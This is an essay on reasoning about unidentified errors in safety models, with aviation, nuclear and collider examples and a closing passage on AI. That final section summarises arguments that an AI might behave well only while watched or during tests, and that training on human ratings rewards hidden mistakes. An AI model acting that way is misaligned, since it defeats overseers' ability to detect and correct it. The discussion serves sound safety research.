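Rescher (2012) argues in *How Modeling Can Go Wrong* that people can know that there are facts they do not know, but cannot say which ones, because identifying such a fact would require already knowing it. Condition 2 of the unawareness theorem is similar in that nobody knows they are unaware of a particular thing, but it allows them to know that they are unaware of something. Halpern and Rêgo (2009) developed a logic that can express this difference in *Reasoning about Knowledge of Unawareness*.

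A set of carefully checked beliefs can be likely to contain an error even when each belief is almost certainly true. Suppose a safety argument depends on 200 assumptions, each with an independent 99% chance of being true. The chance that at least one is false is about 87%.

Rescher doubts that anyone can measure the extent of their ignorance, because they cannot compare what they know with what they do not. He is right about undiscovered knowledge as a whole, but too pessimistic about repeated events. The Good–Turing method, for example, estimates the probability that the next failure will be of a kind not yet seen.

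A history of surprises is weaker evidence, but it covers errors that no sample includes. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) describes how fatigue destroyed two Comet airliners in 1954, four B-47 bombers in 1958, an F-111 in 1969 and a Boeing 707 in 1977. Engineers changed their methods after the earlier failures, but fatigue kept causing failures they did not expect. By 1978 they had good reason to think that their understanding of fatigue still contained a dangerous error, though they could not identify it from the record.

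## Allowing for model errors nobody has identified

People who suspect a model has an error they cannot identify can still allow for it. For example, they can assume that a risk is higher than calculated, or add a safety margin to a design in case its formulas are wrong. Either way, they need some idea of how likely an error is and how much harm it could do.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

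Suppose a safety report concludes that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the probability only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound and ¬A means that it is flawed, then

$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A)$$

The report provides only P(X | A). Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument looks very solid, with a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and that a catastrophe would still be unlikely if there were one, again with a chance of one in 1,000. Multiplying these gives one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure. The effect depends on how small the calculated risk is:

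| Calculated risk | Risk after allowing for a flaw |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10 |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in a million |
| Impossible | 1 in a million |

Refining the calculation within the same argument cannot bring the total below one in a million. A flaw could also mean the true risk is lower than the report concluded, but when the calculated risk is almost zero, nearly every other possible value is higher.

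Ord and colleagues divide A into three parts. The background theory must be adequate (T), the model must apply it adequately to the case (M), and the calculations must be correct (C):

$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C)$$

Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was flawed because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant physics, but their model left out reactions involving lithium-7, so the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Risk analysts usually consider uncertainty about models and parameters, but they can miss failures of theory and slips in arithmetic.

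### How often careful arguments are wrong

Ord and colleagues start with a 2007 analysis of biomedical papers, which found that journals had retracted about six in 100,000. It estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. That estimate probably understates the rate of serious flaws, because many flawed papers stay in print. In hospitals, where mistakes can kill, about 1% to 2% of the drug doses staff gave were wrong. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Few of those errors would overturn a paper's conclusion, so the 11% is weak evidence about how often whole arguments fail.

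Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into the same matter. A 1999 safety analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the calculated risk.

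The argument treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies under natural particle collisions as evidence of safety. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this was flawed, because people would always find that their own planet had survived, however dangerous such collisions were. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The case supports Ord and colleagues' claim that experts overlook flaws, but it also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so P(X | ¬A) may be small even when P(¬A) is not.

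Long arguments need very reliable parts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examined part of an argument that an AI system could not help anyone carry out cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, but 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each, assuming that they were independent and all had to hold.

### Does this forbid everything?

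Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil, even though no argument that they are safe is certain. Their reason is that nobody knows of a mechanism by which dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two risks cancel.

This works for the pencil but not for the colliders, because critics had described how switching one on could be worse than leaving it off. For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, Ord and colleagues considered a limit of 1,000 expected deaths as an illustration. With 6.5 billion people at risk and a one in 10,000 chance of a flaw in the safety argument, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good argument for a figure that low. The formula shows that people have to justify this probability, but it gives no way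 to estimate it.

Independent arguments can reduce the risk that remains. A 2008 analysis gave three reasons not to fear black holes from the Geneva collider. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and the Earth would already have captured similar ones made by cosmic rays without harm. And if they were stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million. But a shared mistake would make joint failure more likely, as it does with separately written versions of a program.

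### A new aircraft with a safe record

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, apply the same reasoning to systems that regulators have certified as safe. Such certificates are sometimes wrong, as accidents involving the Boeing 737 MAX showed. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives an example in which 90% of newly certified airliner designs have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, and the other 10% have a probability of 10⁻². Someone who boards a new design without knowing which kind it is faces a risk of up to

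$$0.9 \times 10^{-7} + 0.1 \times 10^{-2} \approx 10^{-3}$$

This is about 10,000 times the certified figure, and nearly all of it comes from the designs whose certificates are wrong. Halving the share of those designs would halve it, while improving the others to 10⁻⁹ would barely change it.

Safe flights provide evidence that a design is one of the good ones. Let y be the certified rate, z the rate of a bad design and x the chance that the design is bad. After n flights without an accident, Bayes' rule gives the risk on the next flight as

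$$\frac{(1-x)\,y\,(1-y)^n + x\,z\,(1-z)^n}{(1-x)(1-y)^n + x\,(1-z)^n}$$

A design with a rate of 10⁻² would survive 1,000 flights only about 0.004% of the time. So after 1,000 safe flights, the chance that the design is bad falls from 10% to about one in 200,000, and the risk falls to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

But this calculation assumes that every bad design has an accident rate of exactly one in 100. If nobody knows that rate, the record is less reassuring. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) proves that an assessor can get an upper bound by choosing the z that makes the formula as large as possible. After 1,000 flights without an accident, the worst value is about one in 960. A much higher rate would probably have caused an accident already, and a much lower one would add less risk. The bound is about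 4 × 10⁻⁵, more than 250 times the figure for two fixed rates.

| Safe flights so far | Risk per million flights if bad designs have a rate of 1 in 100 | Upper bound if their rate is unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 390 | 390 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 39 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The two columns agree at 100 flights because one in 100 is almost exactly the worst rate for a record of that length. When the rate is unknown, it takes about a million safe flights to get the reassurance that the fixed rates gave after a thousand.

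Without further assumptions, the bound can never fall below the certified rate, because the method assumes that a system meeting that rate fails exactly that often. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% confident that a system fails on at most five in 10,000 demands. The expert's bound starts at about 105 in 10,000 and falls to 5.7 after 50 demands without a failure, but more successes can never take it below five. If the expert also sees a 50% chance that the system has no faults, the bound falls to about 1.9 after 1,000 demands without a failure. Such a belief may be reasonable for a simple program that someone has checked mathematically.

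A strong prior belief can also make a record seem more informative than it is. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, argue that someone who is 95% confident that a system has no critical faults, and sees it run for n hours without failing, can expect another 10n hours without a critical failure. Under the worst assumption about how often a faulty system fails, the chance of surviving those 10n hours is about 96%. But the prior belief alone implied at least a 95% chance of surviving any period, so the record adds only about one percentage point.

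Operators usually introduce a new system in small numbers and expand as its record grows. The formula supports this practice. With the same 10% doubt and an unknown bad rate, an airline that doubles its total number of flights at each stage faces at most about a 2.6% chance of an accident in the next stage, as long as the total stays far below ten million. The first flights, however, have no earlier flights to judge them by. Salako and Muhammad describe similar work on self-driving cars that ties each stage of deployment to a cautious forecast of how long the cars will keep operating safely.

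A failure-free record is also weaker evidence of safety after conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a self-driving car that has completed 200 scenarios without failure in a new setting. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raised the assessor's confidence in the car's safety from 84.4% to 89.9%. Further scenarios from the old setting would have added little.

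The 10% share of bad designs is only an illustration, and assessors need a figure based on evidence. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given standard would ever fail because of a certain kind of flaw, or counting how many such systems have never failed in use. But certifiers may judge their own standards too kindly, and a system that has not failed may simply have had little use.

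### Backup claims

The upper bound of 10% for the first flight is so high because the assessor assumes nothing about a bad design, not even that it can take off. A backup claim sets a limit on the risk from a bad design, one that is weaker than the main claim's but more certain. For example, the engineers might show that even if their main argument is wrong, the aircraft's mechanical controls and the pilots' training keep the accident rate below one in 1,000.

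If the assessor is certain of this backup claim, the bound for the first flight falls from one in 10 to about one in 10,000. After 100 safe flights, the bound is 91 per million instead of 390. After 1,000, it is 39 per million with or without the backup claim, because by then the record of safe flights is strong evidence against higher rates.

Strigini uses this to explain why regulators like to see seemingly superfluous evidence for a weaker claim, which would be pointless if the main claim were certain. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, conclude that evidence for even modest levels of safety can improve the bounds during early operation, when the main claim is untested.

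A backup claim can also be wrong. If the assessor is only 99% confident in the limit of one in 1,000, the bound for the first flight rises from about one in 10,000 to about one in 900. Most of the new bound comes from the 1% doubt, so Bishop and colleagues propose a chain of claims, each more modest and more certain than the one before. The chain helps only if a mistake in one claim does not undermine the next. For example, training would be a poor backup if the pilots had learned to fly from the same wrong model of the aircraft.

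### Choosing by the worst nearby model

A doubtful model can also affect which action is best. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, propose a rule for a person who has a set of models, Q, and suspects that none of them is correct. The person evaluates each action under every possible probability distribution p, including ones that no model contains, and takes the worst result. To keep far-fetched distributions from dominating, the rule adds a penalty that grows with a distribution's distance from the nearest model. In its most convenient form, the value of an action f is

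$$V(f) = \min_{p}\left\{\int u(f)\,dp + \lambda \min_{q \in Q} D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\right\}$$

Here u(f) measures how good the outcome is, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A small λ makes departures from the models cheap, so it represents a strong fear that they are wrong. The formula simplifies to

$$V(f) = \min_{q \in Q}\left[-\lambda \log \int e^{-u(f)/\lambda}\,dq\right]$$

which needs only the stated models.

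Suppose the crane's engineers can lift a load today or wait for a heavier test of the beam. A successful lift is worth 10, a jam is worth −100, and waiting is worth 5 whatever happens. Their only model gives a 1% chance of a jam, so the expected value of lifting is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100, or 8.9.

| λ | Chance of a jam in the worst case | Value of lifting | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
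| Infinite (no fear of error) | 1% | 8.9 | Lift |
| 100 | 2.9% | 8.0 | Lift |
| 42 | 12% | 5.0 | About equal |
| 20 | 71% | −14.7 | Wait |

At λ = 100, the worst case has an expected payoff of about 6.76 and a penalty of 1.26, which together give 8.0. If the engineers also had a model with a 2% chance of a jam, the rule would use whichever model gave the lower value, and lifting would be worth about 6.1. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also describe a version that averages over the models.

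The rule protects against wrong probabilities for listed outcomes, but not against outcomes that nobody has listed, because it gives an infinite penalty to any distribution that allows an outcome all the models exclude. If the engineers' model allows a jam but not a collapse, the rule leaves out collapse however small λ is.

Once an outcome is on the list, the rule can give it enormous weight. Suppose the engineers add a collapse with a one-in-a-billion chance and a loss of 10,000. This lowers the ordinary expected value by only about 0.00001, but at λ = 100 it lowers the rule's value from 8 to about −7,900. The engineers' decision would then depend on whether they had set the probability of collapse at zero or one in a billion, a difference they could hardly justify with evidence.

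### Is the allowance just another model?

Every method so far requires someone to choose a number for the size of the unidentified error, such as the chance of a flaw, the share of bad designs or λ. The allowance therefore seems to have the same weakness as the model it is meant to protect.

Researchers often deal with misspecification by enlarging the doubtful model until they can defend it as correct, and then applying standard statistics. In a 1964 method, for example, the statistician Peter Huber assumed that a fraction M of the readings could come from any distribution. The researcher has to set M, and Armstrong (2025) stresses in *Misspecification in Econometrics* that different ways of enlarging a model generally lead to different conclusions.

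Sometimes researchers can avoid choosing a number by considering every possibility. Suppose 80% of the people in a survey answer a yes-or-no question, and 60% of them say yes. If those who did not answer are like the rest, the true share of yes answers is 60%. With no assumption about them, the share lies between 48%, if all of them would have said no, and 68%, if all would have said yes. That range may be narrow enough to base a decision on. For a new aircraft, considering every possibility gives an accident probability anywhere between zero and one, which is too wide a range to help with a decision.

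When the engineers must use a number, they can find the value at which their decision would change. Lifting is better than waiting as long as the chance of a jam is below about 4.5%. They can then discuss whether a model that gives 1% could be wrong by a factor of four or five, which is easier to judge than λ.

Data can also set a lower limit on λ. At λ = 42, the KL divergence between the worst case and the model is about 0.2, so a test with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would need about 35 lifts to tell them apart. At λ = 100, it would need about 550. If hundreds of lifts under the same conditions have matched the model, setting λ to 42 guards against an error that those lifts would have revealed. The data cannot set this limit for a first lift at 12 tonnes, because all the readings come from lighter loads.

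Leaving out an allowance amounts to setting it at zero, which is usually hard to defend. Ord and colleagues apply this reasoning to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and that people should take the report's figure of one in a billion at face value. The remaining 10% chance that the risk is one in a million still raises the overall estimate to about one in 10 million, 100 times the report's figure. A rough allowance can therefore be better than none, even if the person making it has serious doubts about its size.

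### Safety margins

Engineers often use a simpler allowance. They calculate the load a structure can bear, divide it by a safety factor and forbid any load above the result. They do not need a probability for each possible error, and the same margin can cover several errors at once. Corrosion, a weak support and a wrong formula can all make a beam sag too far, so extra clearance under the beam protects against all of them. It can also protect against causes nobody has thought of. The rule of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues covers such causes only if their effects are on its list. Extra clearance does not, however, protect against failures with other effects, such as a slipping brake.

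A margin also has to be larger than the error. At the 12-tonne limit, the crane's 15-millimetre clearance is 1.25 times the predicted sag. But the beam sags a third more than predicted, so a safety factor of 1.25 is too small. A factor of 1.5 would have lowered the limit to 10 tonnes, where the formula is accurate.

The same factor of 1.5 would fail if the wheels had 30 millimetres of clearance. It would allow loads of 20 tonnes, at which the true sag is 120 millimetres. Using the factor assumes that the error stays in proportion to the prediction, but this error grows much faster. Engineers therefore need either to know something about how a model might fail when they choose a margin, or to limit loads to the range they have tested.

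Margins on probabilities are less reliable than they look. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues show that 99% confidence in a failure probability below 10⁻⁵ does not justify a claim of 10⁻³, although this inference is common and appears to leave a margin of a factor of 100. If nothing is known about the remaining 1%, the bound is about 10⁻², ten times worse than the claim. To support a claim of 10⁻³ from a belief in 10⁻⁴, experts would need 99.91% confidence before seeing any successful operation.

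At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, other equipment provided the margin for error. In the early 1990s, experts could not agree that the software in the station's main protection system would fail on fewer than one in 10,000 demands. A review found that a failure rate of one in 1,000 would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system provided separate protection. Regulators accepted the weaker claim, and extensive testing later supported it with high confidence.

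Engineers can also misread a margin that a fault has partly used up. On space shuttle flights before Challenger broke apart in 1986, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets. In one case the erosion reached only a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in tests, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, rejected that reading because the design had not allowed for any erosion. *Affirmative safety* (2024) quotes the passage in which he called the erosion one of the "warnings that something is wrong". Likewise, if the crane's beam sags 13.75 millimetres under 11.5 tonnes, the formula is already wrong even though the wheels still turn.

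## When to rely on correction after failure and when on foresight

Safety margins, tests and hazard analyses take time and money before anyone benefits from a system, and some of the errors they guard against would never have mattered. People can instead start using the system, watch for failures and repair them. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought societies should usually do this.

### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

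*Searching for Safety* (Wildavsky, 1988) contrasts anticipation, in which a central authority vets new things to prevent errors, with resilience, in which many people try things on a small scale and learn from what goes wrong. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990) reviews the book and identifies three principles behind it. First, nobody can be certain that something is safe. Second, the same thing usually brings both safety and harm, so banning it also removes its benefits. Third, a whole system can adapt to new dangers only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail, as when an economy replaces bankrupt firms with better ones.

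Wildavsky contrasted trial and error with "trial without error", a policy that forbids people to try anything until they have shown that it will do no harm. Wildavsky had already used the phrase as the title of a letter written in April 1979, just after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In the letter, Wildavsky denied that the accident refuted an earlier article's thesis that taking no risks is the greatest risk of all.

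Wildavsky accepted anticipation when people can predict a danger and know what to do about it. The crane's engineers are in this position, because a heavier test would show how far the beam sags, and they could then lower the limit. If people can predict a danger but don't know how to prevent it, or know a remedy but can't tell when they will need it, he recommended relying more on resilience, because precautions might do more harm than good.

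Part of Wildavsky's evidence is that societies have become safer while continually adopting new hazards. He infers that the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short replies that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only recently discovered, and that health improved partly because governments searched for hazards. The overall trend therefore can't show which strategy made societies safer. Short also objects that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms across a whole society and pays little attention to who receives them. For example, a firm that experiments with a chemical may keep the profits while its errors harm the neighbours.

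The principle about risk-taking parts also has a limit. Wildavsky notes that backups work only if they fail independently. Likewise, an economy can learn from one bank's failure, but less easily if that failure brings down all the other banks.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting for harm to appear also makes correction harder, as David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, change is slow and expensive. In his example, people could easily have changed how they built and used cars in 1908, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution cars would eventually cause.

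Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge's advice for keeping control of technology was to prefer technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. Long construction times, large units, heavy investment and specialized infrastructure all make mistakes harder to correct. Suppose a region expects to need 1,000 megawatts of extra power in ten years. It can build one large station, or add a 20-megawatt unit whenever demand requires it. If demand grows only half as much as expected, a region building small units can stop after 25, while one that chose the large station will already have paid for all of it. However, small units may cost more per megawatt.

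Acting on a wrong forecast can also hide the error. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners overestimate future demand and build enough power stations to meet it. Consumers then use more energy because supply is plentiful, so the forecast appears to have been right. The planners never see how little energy people would have used with fewer power stations.

Later experience suggests that the dilemma is less severe than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. Regulators can know what a new engine's exhaust does to people's lungs without fully understanding the engine. Most of the big successes in environmental regulation since the 1970s involved familiar harms like this. Regulators still tended to act late, cleaning up cars only after millions were on the road, but the damage was gradual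 enough for them to catch up. According to the article, risks are harder to manage when the way they cause harm is new, when they depend on how people respond to the technology, or when the technology is a broad capability with no clear boundaries.

### When correction works

These arguments suggest relying on correction when failures are visible, survivable, traceable, likely to recur and easy to fix. The crane's jam met all five conditions. The wheels stuck in plain sight and nobody was hurt. The engineers traced the problem to the formula with a few measurements. They expected to lift heavy loads again, so the lesson was useful, and they only had to change a limit in the controller.

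The harm from leaded petrol was hard to see. John Wentworth (2022) notes in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that lead made engines run more smoothly, but its harm to people became apparent only after decades of large-scale use. No laboratory trial of the fuel could have shown it. Experts made the harm even harder to see. According to Genus and Stirling, lead research in the 1930s was dominated by one scientist, whose findings led to a mistaken threshold for safe exposure.

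Whether a failure is survivable depends partly on how the system is introduced. If a company updates the software on one crane first and that crane drops a load, the company can stop the update. If it updates a thousand cranes overnight, the same fault may cause many accidents before anyone can respond.

A failure is traceable if people can find its cause, as investigators did for Aloha Flight 243 without recovering the missing section of fuselage. It is repeatable if similar systems will face similar conditions again. A precise lesson about one unusual machine is of little use if nobody builds another. An error is harder to fix when people have built more around it, so a wrong limit in a controller is easier to correct than a city designed for cars.

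### The price of learning from failure

Even when all five conditions hold, someone has to suffer the failure that reveals the error. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, calculates how many failures this takes. Let d be the probability that a failure leads to a successful fix, which is the chance that engineers diagnose the fault multiplied by the chance that they then repair it correctly. The fault causes exactly n failures if the first n − 1 attempts to fix it fail and the next one succeeds, so the average number of failures is

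$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n\,(1-d)^{n-1}\,d = \frac{1}{d}$$

If engineers always succeed, each fault costs one failure. If they succeed one time in ten, it costs ten on average. With N dangerous faults, and a probability a that any one failure becomes an accident, the expected number of accidents over the life of all the systems in use is at most

$$\frac{N a}{d}$$

Bishop applies this to an aircraft control system with one dangerous fault. Each failure has a one-in-ten chance of leading engineers to fix the fault, and pilots and backup systems prevent an accident in 999 failures out of 1,000. The fault therefore causes at most ten failures and 0.01 accidents on average, however many aircraft have it.

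The formula does not include the fault's failure rate. A rare fault takes longer to appear than a common one, but it causes the same number of failures before someone removes it. This is useful when the system model may be wrong. If engineers tested the software against a mistaken description of what it had to do, their estimate of its failure rate may be worthless, but the limit on accidents still holds as long as N includes the mistakes in the description. N is then partly a count of errors that nobody has identified, and Bishop's value of 1 is an assumption.

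The formula also assumes that nobody uses the system while engineers are working on a fix. Bishop therefore considers a fleet that keeps flying during the three months a fix takes. The fleet gains ten of the control systems a month, and each is in use 60% of the time. Bishop's formulas give these figures for the first five years:

| Failures per flying hour | Expected failures if nobody fixes the fault | Upper limit with fixing |
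| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7,900 | 58 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 790 | 21 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 79 | 13 |

Reducing the failure rate a hundredfold prevents most of the failures in the middle column but lowers the limit with fixing by less than a factor of five. In the middle row, fixing reduces the expected number of accidents from about 0.8 to 0.02, or roughly 2.6 per billion flying hours. (Bishop reports 1.3, but the paper's total for flying hours is twice what its own formula gives.)

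An average over five years does not show how much risk the first passengers bear. At one failure per 10,000 hours, they face an accident rate of one in 10 million per hour, a hundred times the usual limit for such systems. Bishop acknowledges that regulators do not accept this kind of argument, and suggests using it to support a main claim that the software has no dangerous faults. If that claim were wrong, there would still be about a 98% chance that the fault never caused an accident.

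The calculation depends heavily on a, the fraction of failures that are accidents. If every failure is an accident, a is 1, and discovering each fault through failure takes at least one accident. In Bishop's example, learning from failure does little harm because the backups prevent nearly all failures from becoming accidents.

The same reasoning gives a rough test for when to search for errors in advance. Suppose a search would find a share f of the faults and each failure costs L. Leaving aside the cost of the repairs, the search is worth its own cost, S, if

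$$\frac{f N L}{d} > S$$

Suppose engineers expect two faults, a search would find half of them, and each failure has a 50% chance of leading to a fix, so that an unfound fault causes two failures on average. Spending up to $20,000 on the search is then justified if a failure costs $10,000, and up to $20 million if it costs $10 million. Wildavsky's complaint is in effect that regulators underestimate S, the cost of the search, because they leave out the benefits people lose while they wait. The formula stops being useful if a failure could destroy the people who would learn from it, because 1/d, the average number of failures before a fix, assumes that they can try again.

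### How airliners became reliable

Civil aviation is an impressive example of learning from failure. Critical aircraft systems are supposed to fail less than once in a billion hours, a rate no test can demonstrate, yet the service records of most modern airliners are consistent with it. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) tries to explain how this is possible.

Officially, regulators predict an aircraft's reliability by testing its parts and combining the results in a calculation. Downer doubts that this method could make their predictions as accurate as they are, because people still dispute what even simple tests show. For example, testers fire dead birds into an engine to find out whether it can survive a bird strike, and experts argue about the kind, number and speed of the birds. Downer thinks regulators actually rely on the record of earlier aircraft. They check that a new design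 differs little from its predecessors and expect it to be about as reliable.

Correcting errors after failure works in aviation because manufacturers change their designs slowly. Airlines would have saved a lot of fuel with lighter composite materials and electronic flight controls, but manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used both for decades. Because the designs are similar, lessons from one aircraft also apply to the next. After two Comet airliners broke up, investigators found that cracks had started at the corners of their rectangular windows, and later airliners have had rounded ones. High reliability takes a long time to achieve because, as Downer's essay *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* explains, each tenfold improvement requires engineers to deal with events ten times rarer, and only long service reveals most of them.

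Concorde's manufacturers abandoned the familiar airliner design. It flew at twice the speed of other airliners and needed new wings, alloys and landing gear. It had one fatal accident in 27 years, but only 14 aircraft entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights. A passenger on an ordinary airliner had roughly a one in 10 million chance of dying per flight, according to a 1998 estimate that Downer cites. Even allowing for the uncertainty of estimating from a single accident, Concorde's rate was probably at least one in 2 million. Before the crash in 2000, its record of no fatal accidents could not have ruled out a rate as high as one in 17,000.

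Concorde is only one unusual aircraft, so it can't prove Downer's explanation, and its supersonic speed may have made it more dangerous regardless of how familiar its design was. It is also hard to say how much change is too much. Downer considers composites a cautious step, while other researchers found that many aviation engineers consider them a radical one. But Downer's explanation accounts for how the predictions could be so good when the tests behind them are so debatable, and the official explanation does not.

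This is possible for few other technologies. There were only about 400 working nuclear reactors in 2011, and even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, their combined record would have been about ten times too short to demonstrate the reliability that regulators require. Reactors also differ from one another much more than airliners do. After the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed that other plants had different designs. Downer points out that, by the same logic, one plant's years of safe operation are little evidence that another is safe.

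*Social Control of Technological Risks* nevertheless counts nuclear power as a success, because it looks at deaths, whereas Downer looks at how often reactors fail. Downer cites estimates of one serious meltdown in every 1,300 to 3,600 years of reactor operation, far more often than official assessments predicted. The article reports that radiation from Three Mile Island and Fukushima killed few people or none, while about 4,000 may eventually die because of Chernobyl. Coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010. So the predictions of reliability may have been wrong, but the harm was still lower than many people feared, partly because containment and evacuation limited it. Bishop's a accounts for this possibility that a meltdown doesn't become a disaster.

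An industry can also lose the habits that made it reliable. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, apparently because someone had not fitted its bolts. Downer finds this more worrying than a mysterious failure. Ordinary quality checks should catch missing bolts, and a company that misses them may also be neglecting the slower and more expensive work of learning from rare events.

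### The dispute over trial and error in AI

AI developers share one of aviation's advantages, because a popular system quickly accumulates a long record of use. But aircraft designs are stable, while AI developers often replace a system within months with a more capable one and may not know which lessons from the old one still apply.

Wentworth argues that the most serious dangers from AI will come from problems that trial and error cannot solve, because people will probably fix a problem if they can see it and keep adjusting the design. Researchers who want to prevent a catastrophe should therefore concentrate on cases where trial and error fails. This is a good reason to study such cases, but the argument depends on people carrying out the fixes that trial and error makes possible. They don't always do so promptly. Leaded petrol, for example, stayed on sale long after some scientists had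 warned about it.

Wentworth describes several situations that each remove a condition for correcting errors after failure. An AI might become much more capable so suddenly that people could not survive the first failure. It might also behave well only because it knows people are watching.

Attempts to fix problems can make them less visible. Wentworth imagines a manager who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages. The easiest way to earn the money is to stop the software from reporting errors. Wentworth thinks that training an AI on people's ratings has the same effect, because it rewards whatever looks good to them, including mistakes they can't see. Large organizations have always hidden problems this way, and Wentworth attributes the fact that they haven't destroyed humanity to their limited power.

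People may also fail to ask the right question. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, builds it, finds that it works perfectly and publishes the plans. Nobody asks whether it could be turned into a bomb. Testing how well the generator worked would never have prompted that question, though a hazard analysis that considered deliberate misuse might have.

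#### Foreseeing difficulties

If some failures will come too late to learn from, people have to find them in advance by reasoning. Arbital's *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties* defends this approach, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have used in work on AI alignment. It mainly discusses an AI that behaves well only until it passes some level of ability. The AI may not have planned this change, so even a perfect view of its earlier thoughts might not reveal that it was coming.

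As the article argues, one real case of this kind would be enough to show that observation alone is inadequate, but that doesn't mean the difficulties people foresee are the ones that will occur. Researchers have compared hazard analyses with accident records, but the article names no forecast that later events confirmed, and it acknowledges that nobody has a precise model of some of the predicted problems. A long list of unlikely difficulties could also take up the time needed for the likely ones.

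#### The first critical attempt

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky stresses that people will have to align a dangerously capable AI on the "first critical try", without the simple and reliable methods that researchers normally discover only after decades of work. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares this to launching a space probe. NASA lost contact with its $813 million Mars Observer after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that during the long flight, fuel vapours had leaked past a valve that nobody could go and replace, then exploded when the engine restarted.

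In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, agrees that the first critical attempt has to succeed but disagrees that people can learn nothing from experiments and failures before it. Researchers can build small models of the failures they fear and try to repair them. Christiano worries that nothing forces developers to do so, because they can build a more powerful AI without having solved the problem, which makes the difficulty more institutional than scientific.

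*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* raises a related objection, that the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discusses accidents with reactors and spacecraft but leaves out the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that returned. Those examples would be irrelevant if AI had a single threshold beyond which everything was lost, but according to the review, experience so far shows no sign of one. A reader replied that a gradual approach does not remove the problem, because at some point people go from failures they can observe to failures that kill the observers, and their methods have to keep working across that change.

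Engineers who increase the load on the beam in small steps will notice the harmless extra millimetre at 11 tonnes before the crane jams, but small steps would not help if the beam snapped without warning. Christiano's position is strong if dangerous AI behaviour also produces a harmless early sign, and otherwise Yudkowsky's is. An AI that recognized tests and behaved well in them would give no such sign, even if the underlying problem had grown gradually.

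#### How good are the chances?

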